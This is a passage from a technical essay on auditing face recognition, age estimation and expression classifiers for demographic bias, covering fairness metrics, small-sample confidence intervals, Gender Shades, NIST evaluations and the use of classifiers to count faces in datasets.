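The ISO drafters seem to have reached a similar view. Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, listed combined measures as "deprecated" in the draft at the time. The published standard includes the ratio to the geometric mean and the Gini coefficient in its main text, and moves combined measures to a non-binding annex. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) confirms that the standard prescribes no single score. The standard may still change, since ISO has marked it for revision.

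None of these metrics takes accuracy into account. A matcher that calls every pair a match treats all groups alike but is useless. Howard and colleagues therefore plotted GARBE against overall FNMR and discarded every algorithm that another beat on both measures. Nine of the 126 remained. One missed 0.22% of same-person pairs and had a GARBE of 0.54, while another missed 0.38% and had a GARBE of 0.37. A buyer still has to decide whether more even error rates are worth the extra misses.

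### Studies of metrics that disagree

Real tests also produce such conflicts. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* trained the ArcFace matcher with a smaller and a larger neural network and tested both on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW). The larger network looked fairer with a separate threshold for each group, because the standard deviation of accuracy across the four ethnic groups fell from 0.93 to 0.67 points. It looked less fair with one threshold for everyone, because the Gini coefficient rose from 0.64 to 0.88 for false matches and from 0.13 to 0.16 for false non-matches.

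The paper also compared ten training and correction methods on the larger network. DeSCon-Hard, which the paper introduces, had the widest spread of accuracy but tied for the second-lowest Gini coefficient for false matches, so a buyer could have ranked it last or near the top depending on the measure used.

The Gini coefficients for false matches on RFW are less certain than their four decimal places suggest. All of them are very close to odd multiples of 1/33, which is what four groups of equal size would give if each matcher had made only 11 false matches in total. In that case, moving two false matches to a different group could change the coefficient from 0.64 to 0.88. The larger network also had higher Gini coefficients on the two other test sets, so its disadvantage is probably real, but the small differences between methods on RFW may well be noise.

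Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, tried to measure how much these metrics disagree. The study ran FaceNet on Labeled Faces in the Wild, which has no demographic labels, so it grouped people by the first letter of their names (A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z). It then compared metrics such as accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate using a "Fairness Disagreement Index". For each pair of metrics, the index averages how differently the two score the groups and how differently they rank them, with 0 meaning complete agreement. Across five thresholds, the index was 1.10–1.14 for FaceNet and 0.99–1.05 for ArcFace, which Alsayed interprets as substantial disagreement.

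I don't think the numbers support that. In the only table of group results, every metric ranks the groups in the same order. The A–F group has the highest accuracy and the lowest value on both error rates, and the S–Z group has the reverse. The published formula doesn't adjust for the fact that high accuracy is good while high error rates are bad, and it gives an index of 0.91 for this table. Converting accuracy to an error rate first lowers the index to 0.02. The table also lists the A–F group's accuracy as 90%, but the group's listed error rates of 5% and 3% imply an accuracy between 95% and 97%.

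*When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, by the testing company Fime and academic partners, compares 19 metrics under varied conditions and concludes that the right one depends on the type of bias. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, summarizes the finding as "no single metric is reliable." The System 1 and System 2 example supports the same conclusion on a smaller scale. The disagreements are mostly predictable from the formulas, so if testers publish each group's rates, readers can calculate any metric they prefer.

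### What a small sample can rule out

Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 30 photographs of older Black women, each showing a different person. It would be wrong to report an error rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent photographs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

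If a classifier makes no errors on n photographs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The exact limit is 9.5% for 30 photographs and 1% for 300. A classifier that makes no errors on photographs of 30 older Black women could therefore still fail on almost one in ten people in that group.

Measuring the false match rate (FMR) takes far more data. To show that an FMR is below 0.00001, a tester needs about 300,000 independent pairs with no false matches. With the 406 pairs of older women in FACES, a tester could at best show that the FMR is below 0.7%.

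When there are some errors, the tester should give a confidence interval. A method that produces 95% intervals will, over many repeated tests, cover the true rate 95% of the time. The textbook version adds and subtracts about two standard errors, but it breaks down near zero. With no errors, it has a width of zero, as if the tester were certain. The Wilson interval behaves better:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

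where $\hat p$ is the observed error rate and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 8 errors on 50 photographs, a rate of 16%, it runs from 8% to 29%.

A gap between two groups is less certain than either rate. Suppose a gender classifier makes 8 errors on the 197 Black people in the Chicago Face Database and 4 on the 183 White people. The rates are 4.1% and 2.2%, a difference of 1.9 points. The 95% interval for the difference, using the usual approximation, runs from −1.6 to 5.4 points. This result is consistent with the classifier being slightly better on Black people or much worse. Detecting a true gap between 4% and 2% with 80% probability takes about 1,140 people in each group, more than the whole database contains.

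A finding of no significant difference doesn't mean that the classifier is fair. Small tests often produce that result, and a company that wanted it could get it by testing few people. Reporting the interval is more honest, because it shows that a gap of 5 points is still possible. Very large test sets can lead to the opposite mistake. With a million independent comparisons per group, the difference between error rates of 1.00% and 1.05% is statistically significant, but few people would care about it.

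### Many photographs of one person

These calculations assume that every photograph is independent of the others, which is not true of several pictures of one person. When each person has $m$ photographs and the correlation between errors on the same person is $\rho$, a standard correction divides the number of photographs by

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

FACES has 684 pictures of its 57 oldest people, 12 of each. These carry as much information as about 214 independent pictures if $\rho$ is 0.2, and only 57 if $\rho$ is 1.

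Uncertainty is harder to estimate for false matches, because each comparison involves two people and each person is in many comparisons. Someone with a common type of face can cause many false matches. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, simulated two matchers with identical false match rates of 10%, using 50 people with five pictures each, which gives 30,625 pairs of pictures of different people. Three of the six methods they tried, including a Wilson interval that treated the pairs as independent, could lead a tester to conclude wrongly that one matcher was worse.

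Many testers use the bootstrap to account for dependence between results. They draw people at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have as many as before, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. They include all of a person's results each time that person is drawn. They then recalculate the error rate, repeat the procedure a few thousand times, and measure how much the rate varies. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) does this 2,000 times and also recalculates the threshold each time. This makes sense when the threshold was chosen using the same photographs, because a different sample would have led to a different threshold.

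Resampling people rather than comparisons is essential, but it isn't always enough. If a group has no errors, every resample has none either, and the bootstrap gives the same false certainty as the textbook interval. Fogliato and colleagues found that even good bootstrap methods gave intervals that were too narrow when error rates were close to zero. Small intersectional groups often have both few errors and repeated people. Fogliato and colleagues recommend a Wilson interval for such cases, with the variance adjusted for dependence, and have published software to calculate it.

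### Noisy ratios and many comparisons

Small samples affect ratios more than they affect differences. In the Chicago example, the ratio of the two error rates is 1.9, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 6.1. One fewer error on White people would raise the ratio to 2.5.

Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, simulated tests in which every group had the same true FNMR of 2.5% and each person made ten attempts. With 400 people in six groups, a group's rate had to be about 3.5 points from the overall rate to stand out at 95% confidence. Measured as a ratio, it had to differ by a factor of 536. That factor is an average over 1,000 simulated tests, and a few extreme ones probably pushed it up. With 1,200 people, the margins were 1.8 points and a factor of 2.8. When a group had no errors, they replaced the zero with 1.5 divided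 by the number of people, half the limit from the rule of three. A tester has to make some such choice to calculate a ratio, and should mention it in the report.

Comparing more groups also raises the chance of a false finding. In its tests of false matches, NIST divides people into 50 groups by region of birth, age and sex, which makes 1,225 pairs. If a tester compared every pair at the usual 5% significance level, about 61 would show a significant difference even if the algorithm had the same false match rate for every group.

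A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With eight groups and 28 pairs, each comparison needs a p-value below 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to detect, so it helps to choose a few important comparisons in advance. The same caution applies to significance tests of working systems, such as those in the UK police audit described later.

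Schuckers and colleagues set a single margin for all groups. In each bootstrap sample they record the largest deviation of any group from the overall error rate, then set the margin from the distribution of those maximums. They tested this on 13,160 people from MORPH-II, the mugshot collection, with a threshold that gave an FMR of 10%, far looser than a real system would use. The overall FNMR was 3.0% and the 95% margin was 0.9 points, so a group counted as different if its FNMR fell outside 2.0% to 3.9%. White people (5.3%) and women (5.7%) were outside that range, while Black people (2.4%), men (2.5%) and all three age groups were within it.

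People aged 17 to 30 had an FNMR of 3.5%. When Schuckers and colleagues looked at age alone, using ratios and 90% confidence, this group stood out, but it would not have at 95% confidence. A tester who tries several versions of the analysis can therefore usually find one that gives the desired answer, so the researchers advise choosing a single approach before looking at the data.

The method compares each group's rate with the overall rate. About four-fifths of the comparisons in this test involved Black people, so they largely determined the overall rate, and their own rate could hardly have differed from it. An auditor who wants to know the gap between Black and White people should calculate it directly.

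### What to report

The ISO standard has clauses on reporting the test design, the intended use, the people tested, the threshold and the handling of exceptions. As a minimum, a report should give:

- The system's version and settings, the threshold, who chose it and on what data, and confirmation that it was the same for every group.
- For every group, including intersectional ones, the number of people, photographs and comparisons, and the number of errors of each kind. With these counts a reader can calculate any of the metrics above.
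- Where the demographic labels came from, and how many photographs the system could not process.
- The difference and the ratio for each comparison, with confidence intervals, and whether the method allowed for repeated photographs of one person.
- How many comparisons the tester made, and which of them were in the plan before the test.
- For any summary metric, its formula and weights, and what the tester did about groups with no errors.

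The main result of the Chicago example would fit in one sentence: "The classifier made 8 errors on 197 Black people and 4 on 183 White people, a difference of 1.9 points (95% interval −1.6 to 5.4) and a ratio of 1.9 (0.6 to 6.1)."

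## Auditing systems that guess gender, age or expression

An attribute classifier is simpler to audit than a matcher. The auditor compares the output for each photograph with a label, and doesn't have to choose pairs or, often, set a threshold. The quality of the audit depends mostly on the labels. The auditor can check age against a date of birth, but usually has only other people's opinions of the face to go on when labeling an expression.

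### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini began the Gender Shades project in 2016 as a master's thesis at MIT, after having trouble with face detectors, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Existing test sets were little help because most of the people in them had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru put the share at 79.6% in IJB-A and 86.2% in Adience.

They therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, and called the set the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. The populations of these countries include people at both ends of the skin-tone range, and their parliaments have many women. Politicians' names and faces are also public, and most official portraits show someone facing the camera in decent light. A dermatologist assigned the final Fitzpatrick skin type for each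 person. After merging the six types into two groups, Buolamwini and Gebru had 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men.

In 2017 they ran the portraits through three online services that any developer could use: IBM's, Microsoft's, and Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii. They needed no inside access. Each service labelled a face male or female, with these error rates:

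| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

IBM's service misclassified the gender of 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women (35%) and one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. Splitting the errors by gender alone gives 20% for women and 6% for men, and splitting them by skin alone gives 22% for darker skin and 3% for lighter skin. Neither split shows how high the error rate is for darker-skinned women. The 95% interval for that group runs from 29% to 41%, so chance can't explain a gap this size. Biometric Update reports that more than one service was wrong over 40% of the time for women with the darkest skin, compared with 50% for random guessing.

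Oddly, Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men. A classifier with only two answers can make fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other. If it tends to answer "male" for darker-skinned faces, it will get nearly all the darker-skinned men right and many of the darker-skinned women wrong. Someone who looked only at the results for men would have concluded that skin tone made no difference to Face++'s accuracy.

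Skin tone was correlated with country in this dataset, and the European portraits were generally sharper and varied less in pose, so differences in photography could have caused the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament has good portraits and members of every skin type, and found the same pattern. Image quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although the check included only 91 lighter-skinned people.

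### The second audit and the companies' responses

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018. That August, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the services again and added services from Amazon and Kairos, a smaller company. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Service | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
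|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three companies from the first audit had released new versions, IBM within 66 days and the others in just over six months. Their overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the improvement for darker-skinned women did not make the systems less accurate for other people.

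Raji and Buolamwini argue that publicly naming companies prompts them to improve, since the companies named in the first audit did improve, while the two added later, Amazon and Kairos, performed much as the named companies had before that audit. This is plausible but not proven. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as well.

The improvement may also be smaller on other faces, because the companies could have tuned their classifiers to parliamentary portraits like those in the benchmark. They did not have the benchmark itself, but the 2018 paper described it well enough for them to rebuild it.

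IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. Much of the discrepancy arises because IBM counted only answers in which the classifier had at least 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer. Suppose a classifier reaches that confidence for 60 of 100 women and gets two of them wrong, along with 15 of the other 40. Its error rate is 3.3% by IBM's method and 17% by the auditors'. IBM's method suits a product that gives no answer when its confidence is low, provided the report also gives the share of each group that got an answer. The auditors also left out some faces, though fewer, because they excluded those that a service failed to detect.

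Amazon objected that the test covered gender classification, while police used Rekognition to match faces, and that the researchers had not used the latest version. The first objection is fair, and NIST's testers later raised it too. Buolamwini replied that a company with one biased face product probably has bias in its others, and should check them all. An outside auditor can test only the version on sale at the time, which is also the version customers get.

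According to Biometric Update, Buolamwini said the quick improvements disproved the idea that the problem was fundamentally one of physics. The improvements do show that dark skin in an ordinary portrait reflects enough light for software to classify gender. They are weaker evidence about performance on a badly lit street, because the benchmark included no images taken in that setting.

Some companies later dropped the labels. Google removed "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service in 2020, saying that appearance doesn't reveal gender. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its features that guessed gender, age and emotion. Withdrawing a label stops the public service from misclassifying people with it, but the company can keep using the classifier internally, where outsiders can't test it.

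### How NIST measures age estimation

Age estimation, by contrast, has become more common because many countries now require websites to keep children away from some material. A website can estimate a visitor's age from a selfie instead of checking an identity document.

NIST runs the largest public tests. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) used about eleven million photographs from four sources: US visa applications in Mexico, police mugshots, immigration office portraits, and webcam pictures from US border crossings. The ages come from official records. The first results covered six algorithms, and by August 2025 the tables listed 33 from 20 developers.

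The simplest measure is the mean absolute error (MAE),

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\hat a_i-a_i\right|,$$

where $a_i$ is a person's true age and $\hat a_i$ is the estimate. An MAE of 3 means that estimates are wrong by three years on average, in either direction.

The mean absolute error (MAE) is a poor guide to how well an age check works. Suppose two algorithms each see five 17-year-olds. One guesses 20 every time, and the other guesses 17 four times and 32 once. Both have an MAE of 3 years, but only the second mistakes a 17-year-old for someone over 25.

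Shops and websites that check age normally add a safety margin. Under a policy called Challenge 25, the legal limit might be 18, but anyone who looks younger than 25 has to prove their age some other way. NIST therefore also reports two error rates for age checks. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people under the legal limit whom the algorithm places at or above the challenge age and lets through. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people over the limit whom it places below the challenge age, so they face a check they should not need.

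The FPR rises steeply with true age. At a challenge age of 25, regula-000, one of the best algorithms in the 2025 tables, had an FPR of 0.1% for 14-year-olds and 2.4% for 17-year-olds. Pooling everyone from 14 to 17 therefore causes the same problem as the wide age bands described earlier. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that their own pooled samples are unbalanced by age and sex, so it is safer to compare people of exactly the same age.

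### Results by sex and region of birth

Age estimation has improved more slowly than face matching. On the visa photographs NIST used in 2014, the lowest mean absolute error fell from 4.3 years to 3.1 over the following decade.

Error rates differ between groups. In the 2025 tables, 30 of the 33 algorithms had a higher FPR for girls aged 14 to 17 than for boys of the same age, at a challenge age of 25. The unbalanced samples could explain some of this difference, but large gaps remain among people who are all 17. The table below gives results for five algorithms on the immigration office portraits. The last four columns show the share of 17-year-olds whom each algorithm estimated to be 25 or over.

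| Algorithm | MAE, ages 18–24 | Girls born in East Africa | Girls born in Eastern Europe | Boys born in East Africa | Boys born in Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idemia-002 | 2.6 years | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| innovatrics-001 | 2.3 years | 17% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| cvut-001 | 3.2 years | 46% | 4% | 17% | 3% |
| dermalog-001 | 3.3 years | 13% | 31% | 10% | 4% |
| neurotechnology-000 | 3.7 years | 39% | 12% | 76% | 6% |

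Of the 33 algorithms, innovatrics-001 had the second-lowest mean absolute error (MAE) on these portraits, yet it would let about one in six of the East African girls through. A buyer who looked only at MAE would prefer it to idemia-002, which did much better on that group.

The region with the highest error rate varies by algorithm. Most algorithms made the fewest mistakes on East European boys, but dermalog-001 was more than twice as likely to pass an East European girl as an East African one. Girls do not always have a higher rate than boys, as the last row shows. An auditor can't infer one product's gaps from another's, even for the same task and photographs.

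Hanaoka and colleagues summarize the differences between regions with the Gini coefficient, which here gives a better score to an algorithm that makes far more errors. For 17-year-old boys, hzailu-001 has the second-best Gini of the 33 algorithms, at 0.15, because its error rates are high in every region. It judges between 34% and 68% of the boys to be 25 or over, depending on the region. The algorithm with the worst Gini, idemia-002 at 0.75, makes this error for at most 3% of the boys in any region.

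The same table lists eight algorithms with an FPR of "0.000 ± 0.000" for East European boys. An upper limit from the rule of three would be more useful.

The choice of regions also limits the comparison. NIST groups people by region of birth: East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, East Asia, South East Asia or South Asia. It has no category for people born in the Americas, Western Europe or the Middle East, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about Black Americans or most people who will encounter an age check in Britain. Hanaoka and colleagues chose not to estimate skin tone from the photographs, partly for technical reasons and partly because software may react to many other features of a face.

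More recent algorithms have narrowed some of the gaps. In February 2026, ROC's latest entry had an MAE of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest so far, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. In May, Innovatrics reduced its MAE for East African men and women to below 3.5 years, and Cognitec reduced its error for East African women, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. A lower MAE doesn't guarantee that fewer children will pass an age check, so a buyer should still look up the FPR for each group.

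The May results also included an algorithm from Onfido with an FNR of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men, so men faced more unnecessary checks. This may be because the algorithm guesses women to be older than men of the same age. If so, girls would also pass more easily. A fair comparison needs both error rates, because a bias that spares a group's adults unnecessary checks can also let its children through.

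Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reports that the rankings of age estimation algorithms change with the ages tested, demographic groups, image resolution and challenge age. So it makes little sense to ask which algorithm is fairest without saying what it will be used for.

### What this means for online age checks

A website can reduce false positives by raising the challenge age, but more adults then face a further check. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) gives NIST's figures for one developer's algorithm. Moving the challenge age from 25 to 31 cut the false positive rate from 2.9% to 0.3% and raised the share of adults who faced a further check from 8.2% to 19.9%. If 100,000 children and a million adults tried to enter a site, 2,600 fewer children would get in and 117,000 more adults would need to provide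 a document or a credit card.

A higher challenge age also affects groups unequally. With a challenge age of 25, cvut-001 passes nearly half of 17-year-old East African girls and one in 25 East European girls of the same age. If a site set the challenge age strictly enough for East African girls, far more East European women in their late twenties would have to prove their age. Setting a different age for each group would require guessing people's origin from their faces, which would introduce new errors and probably lead to a discrimination claim.

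Photo quality also affects accuracy. Hanaoka and colleagues found that algorithms estimated age less accurately from border webcam pictures than from office portraits of the same people. With jumio-000, for example, the mean absolute error for ages 18 to 24 rose from 3.4 years to 5.6. Officers had people take off their glasses for the office portraits, and glasses change the estimates. None of the four main sets contains phone selfies, which online checks mostly use.

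Website visitors can also retry an age check, which NIST's test doesn't measure. Rijo describes an experiment with a decade of near-daily self-portraits by one man. Even the steadiest algorithm's estimates varied from day to day with a standard deviation of more than two years. Suppose the software estimates a 17-year-old's age as 21 on average, with a standard deviation of two years. A single selfie has about a 2% chance of producing an estimate of 25 or more. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one such estimate would be about 21%. Real attempts made in the same room would be more similar than independent ones, but a site should still limit retries, and an auditor should ask how many it allows.

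Checks at younger ages are even harder. Ofcom, the British regulator, accepts facial age estimation as a way to keep under-18s off adult sites but, according to Rijo, says that far fewer products can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old. A seven-year safety margin would not work for an age limit of 16 on a site whose legitimate users are mostly teenagers, because nearly all of those teenagers would fail the check.

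### Expression and the problem of the right answer

Expression classifiers sort faces into categories such as happy, angry or neutral. The FACES dataset is well suited to testing them by age because people in three age groups posed the same six expressions in one studio. Eugenia Kim and colleagues used FACES to test four commercial services in 2019 and again in 2020 (*Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, 2021). In both years, all four were most accurate on young adults and least accurate on the oldest group. Differences between men and women were small or absent.

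It isn't clear how much of that gap is due to the software, because human raters also do worse on the older faces in FACES. Folds around the mouth and brow could make a neutral face look sad or cross to both people and software. The older people photographed may also have posed their expressions less clearly. Whatever the cause, the service misreads older people's expressions more often, so a care home that buys it will get those errors.

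FACES can't be used to compare races, since everyone in it is White. Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018) used official portraits of 400 professional basketball players. The players were all men, close in age and similarly dressed. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than White players, even when they were smiling to the same degree. Microsoft's service tended to rate the Black players as more contemptuous.

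Those differences in output are not error rates, because nobody had recorded the players' actual expressions. If the Black players had scowled more, even perfectly accurate software would have given them higher anger scores. Comparing players with similar smiles makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The Chicago database offers a better test, because some of the Black and White people in it posed the same expressions on request.

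The people in FACES looked angry because the team had asked them to. A classifier that labels their pictures "angry" has recognized a pose, so even a perfect score on these photographs wouldn't show that it can tell when someone is actually angry.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on whether facial expressions reveal emotions in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But the link varies a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals, and the same expression can go with several emotions. Someone may also scowl because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes. When Microsoft withdrew its emotion-recognition feature, one reason it gave was the lack of agreement about what "emotions" are.

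Recognizing expressions can be useful even without knowing what people feel. A camera that waits for everyone to smile only needs to find smiles, so an audit on posed faces is a reasonable test of it. But if a company sells the same output as a measure of a job applicant's enthusiasm or a driver's anger, the auditor needs independent evidence of what people felt, such as their own reports at the time, and has to check for each group whether the expression matches the feeling. If people in one culture smile more out of politeness, a classifier could label every smile correctly and still overestimate their happiness.

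Rare expressions also complicate audits. FACES has equal numbers of all six expressions, but angry faces are rare in daily life. Suppose 1% of the faces a camera sees are angry, and a classifier catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Only about 14% of its anger alerts would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 10% in another group, only about 7% of its alerts for that group would be correct, and people in that group who weren't angry would be labeled angry twice as often. An accuracy score on a balanced set such as FACES won't reveal this unless the auditor also reports how often faces that aren't angry get the label "angry".

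### Classifiers as measuring instruments

Researchers also use attribute classifiers to check whether an image generator produces too many young White men, or whether a collection of web images lacks older women. They run a classifier on the pictures and count the labels. The counts therefore depend on both the pictures and the classifier's errors, which may be larger for the groups being counted.

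Gender Shades shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose someone had used IBM's 2017 classifier to count the women in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. From the error rates above, it is possible to work out what they would have found:

| | Women, true share | Women, by IBM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned politicians | 46.0% | 36.5% |
| Lighter-skinned politicians | 43.5% | 40.5% |

The classifier's labels would have made women seem less common among the darker-skinned politicians, when they were actually more common. A larger sample with the same error rates, even a million portraits, would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

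*Unmasking LAION-5B* measured the demographic make-up of a web image collection used to train image generators. The study ran two classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace, on 79,902 faces. DeepFace's labels showed fewer Black women than expected, while FairFace's showed slightly more. Both classifiers labeled the same faces, so at least one was wrong.

The classifiers also disagreed about gender. On the English-language part of the collection, FairFace labelled 57% of the faces male, and DeepFace more than 70%. The paper gives a margin of error of about half a point, but this accounts only for chance variation in which faces were sampled, not for the 13-point difference between the classifiers.

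The published accuracy for gender is 94% for FairFace and 97.4% for DeepFace, each measured on a different set of photographs. If both figures held for these faces, the two systems would disagree on at most 8.6% of them. They disagree on at least 13%, so at least one is less accurate here than on the photographs its makers used to test it. If FairFace's 57% is right, DeepFace labels at least about 30% of the women as men.

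The researchers treat agreement between the two classifiers as support for their findings, such as the finding that most of the faces are male. The agreement is some support, but both classifiers may be making the same mistake. All three services in Gender Shades misclassified women more often than men, and any classifier with that fault will overstate the share of men in a roughly balanced set.

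If the error rates are known, the researcher can correct for them. Let $q$ be the share of faces that the classifier labels male, $e_m$ its error rate on men and $e_w$ its error rate on women. The true share of men is then

$$p=\frac{q-e_w}{1-e_m-e_w}.$$

For the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, IBM's labels give $q$ = 61.3%, with error rates of 5.5% and 20.3%, and the formula returns the true 55.4%. The error rates have to come from photographs similar to those being counted, so rates from studio portraits won't correct a count of blurry web pictures. The researcher needs to label a random sample of the collection by hand, preferably for each race and age group separately. For a web collection, even those labels will be guesses, because the researcher doesn't know the people pictured.

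Wei and colleagues tested FairFace more carefully than most when they used it to study faces from eight image generators. On the Chicago photographs, FairFace was 97% accurate for gender and 90% for race. For age, it was 73% accurate across three sets of photographs, two of which included children. It did noticeably worse on Latino and Indian faces than on others. The 19 people who labelled faces for the study identified White, Black and Asian people correctly 89% to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern people with each other. Wei and colleagues therefore merged those three groups into "Others". This makes the labels more reliable, but it could hide a generator's failure to draw any Indian people if the generator drew enough Latinos.

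Their largest findings are too big for such errors to explain. In six of the eight generators, more than 80% of the faces got the label 20–39. Young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces, a quarter of the share the researchers calculated for an unbiased generator. For the true share to match the unbiased one, FairFace would have had to miss three in four young Black women, which is hard to reconcile with its results on the Chicago photographs. The exact figure of 1.3% is less certain. If FairFace wrongly put only one in 200 of the other faces in that group, more than a third of the 1.3% would be errors.

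The findings about emotion are less certain. When the prompt specified a sad, angry, fearful or disgusted person, FairFace labelled more of the faces male. The generator might have a stereotype, or FairFace might be more likely to label a scowling face male. Wei and colleagues checked by prompting the generators for people of a stated gender with each expression, and FairFace's label matched the prompt at least 97% of the time. This is reassuring, but a generator prompted for an angry woman may produce one who is unusually easy to recognize as a woman.

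Their result on attractiveness is less well checked. A set of classifiers rated 46% of the "disgusted" faces as unattractive, compared with 3.4% of the neutral ones. People look less attractive while wrinkling their noses, so the ratings may reflect the grimace more than the sort of person the generator produced.

*Unmasking LAION-5B* found that "anger" was associated with men and "happiness" with women, and a bootstrap gave narrow intervals around both results. But the expression classifier that produced the labels is only 66.4% accurate on its own test set. If it labels men's faces as angry too often, every resample will contain the same error, and the interval will be narrow around the wrong value.

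FACES could help separate the classifier's stereotypes from the generator's, because it contains neutral and angry pictures of the same 171 people. A researcher could run FairFace on both sets and count how often its labels for gender and age change. If it labels more of the women as men in the angry pictures, the researcher could estimate from that increase how much of the effect in generated faces is due to FairFace, at least for White people.

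## Auditing systems that match faces

Auditing a face matcher requires pairs of photographs, and measuring how often it makes false matches requires an enormous number of them. NIST has enough because it can use US immigration and law enforcement photographs of millions of people, along with records of their sex, age and country of birth. Its tests are the main evidence on how well face matching works for different groups.

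### How NIST tests an algorithm

A developer sends NIST its software, and NIST runs it on photographs that the developer never sees, which makes it hard to tune an algorithm to the test. Taking part is free and voluntary, and NIST accepts a new version from each developer as often as every four months. New participants in the identification tests must now reach a minimum accuracy in verification first, as Singal (2026) reported in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. The results do not certify a product, because developers submit prototypes and a customer may receive a different version.

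NIST tests verification algorithms for demographic differences in two parts. To measure false matches, it compares high-quality portraits of different people. To measure false non-matches, it compares a portrait with a medium-quality picture of the same person taken at airport immigration. In each part, an algorithm uses one threshold for all groups. That threshold is set for an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.00003 in the false match test and 0.00001 in the false non-match test, so the two published tables don't describe quite the same system.

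NIST pairs people of the same sex, age group and region of birth because algorithms are more likely to falsely match people who share these traits. Grother reports that among men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm, innovatrics_011, falsely matched two Ghanaians about once in 1,550 comparisons, but a Ghanaian and a Pole no more than about once in a million. NIST (2019) narrowed the pairs in steps, first to people from the same country, then to the same sex as well, and finally to the same age group.

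### The 2019 study

Grother and colleagues tested the 189 algorithms in their 2019 study on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US mugshots, portraits of applicants for immigration benefits, visa photographs and border-crossing pictures. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other images, the team used country of birth instead, and included only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

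False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates (FNMRs) usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration portraits, West Africans, East Africans and East Asians had the most false matches and Eastern Europeans the fewest. Women had more than men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false match rates, and rates were also elevated for African Americans and Asians.

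The ranking of groups by false match rate depended partly on who had built the algorithm. Several algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, and NIST later noted that some Chinese algorithms had higher rates in Europe. A few highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives between groups.

### The current verification results

NIST's summary table for verification dates from 5 March 2025. For each algorithm it lists the highest and lowest FMR among 50 groups (five regions, five age bands and two sexes), and the ratio between them. The Federation of American Scientists analyzed this table in 2026:

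| Groups compared | Algorithms | Ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|---|
| West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged 35–50 | The most accurate one | 358 |
| West Africans and Eastern Europeans | Average of the top ten | About 23 |
| Women and men | Average of the top ten | About 4.6 |
| People over 65 and people aged 20–35 | Average of the top ten | About 2.9 |

(NIST's notes call the African column "E. Africa", so one of the two labels may be a slip.)

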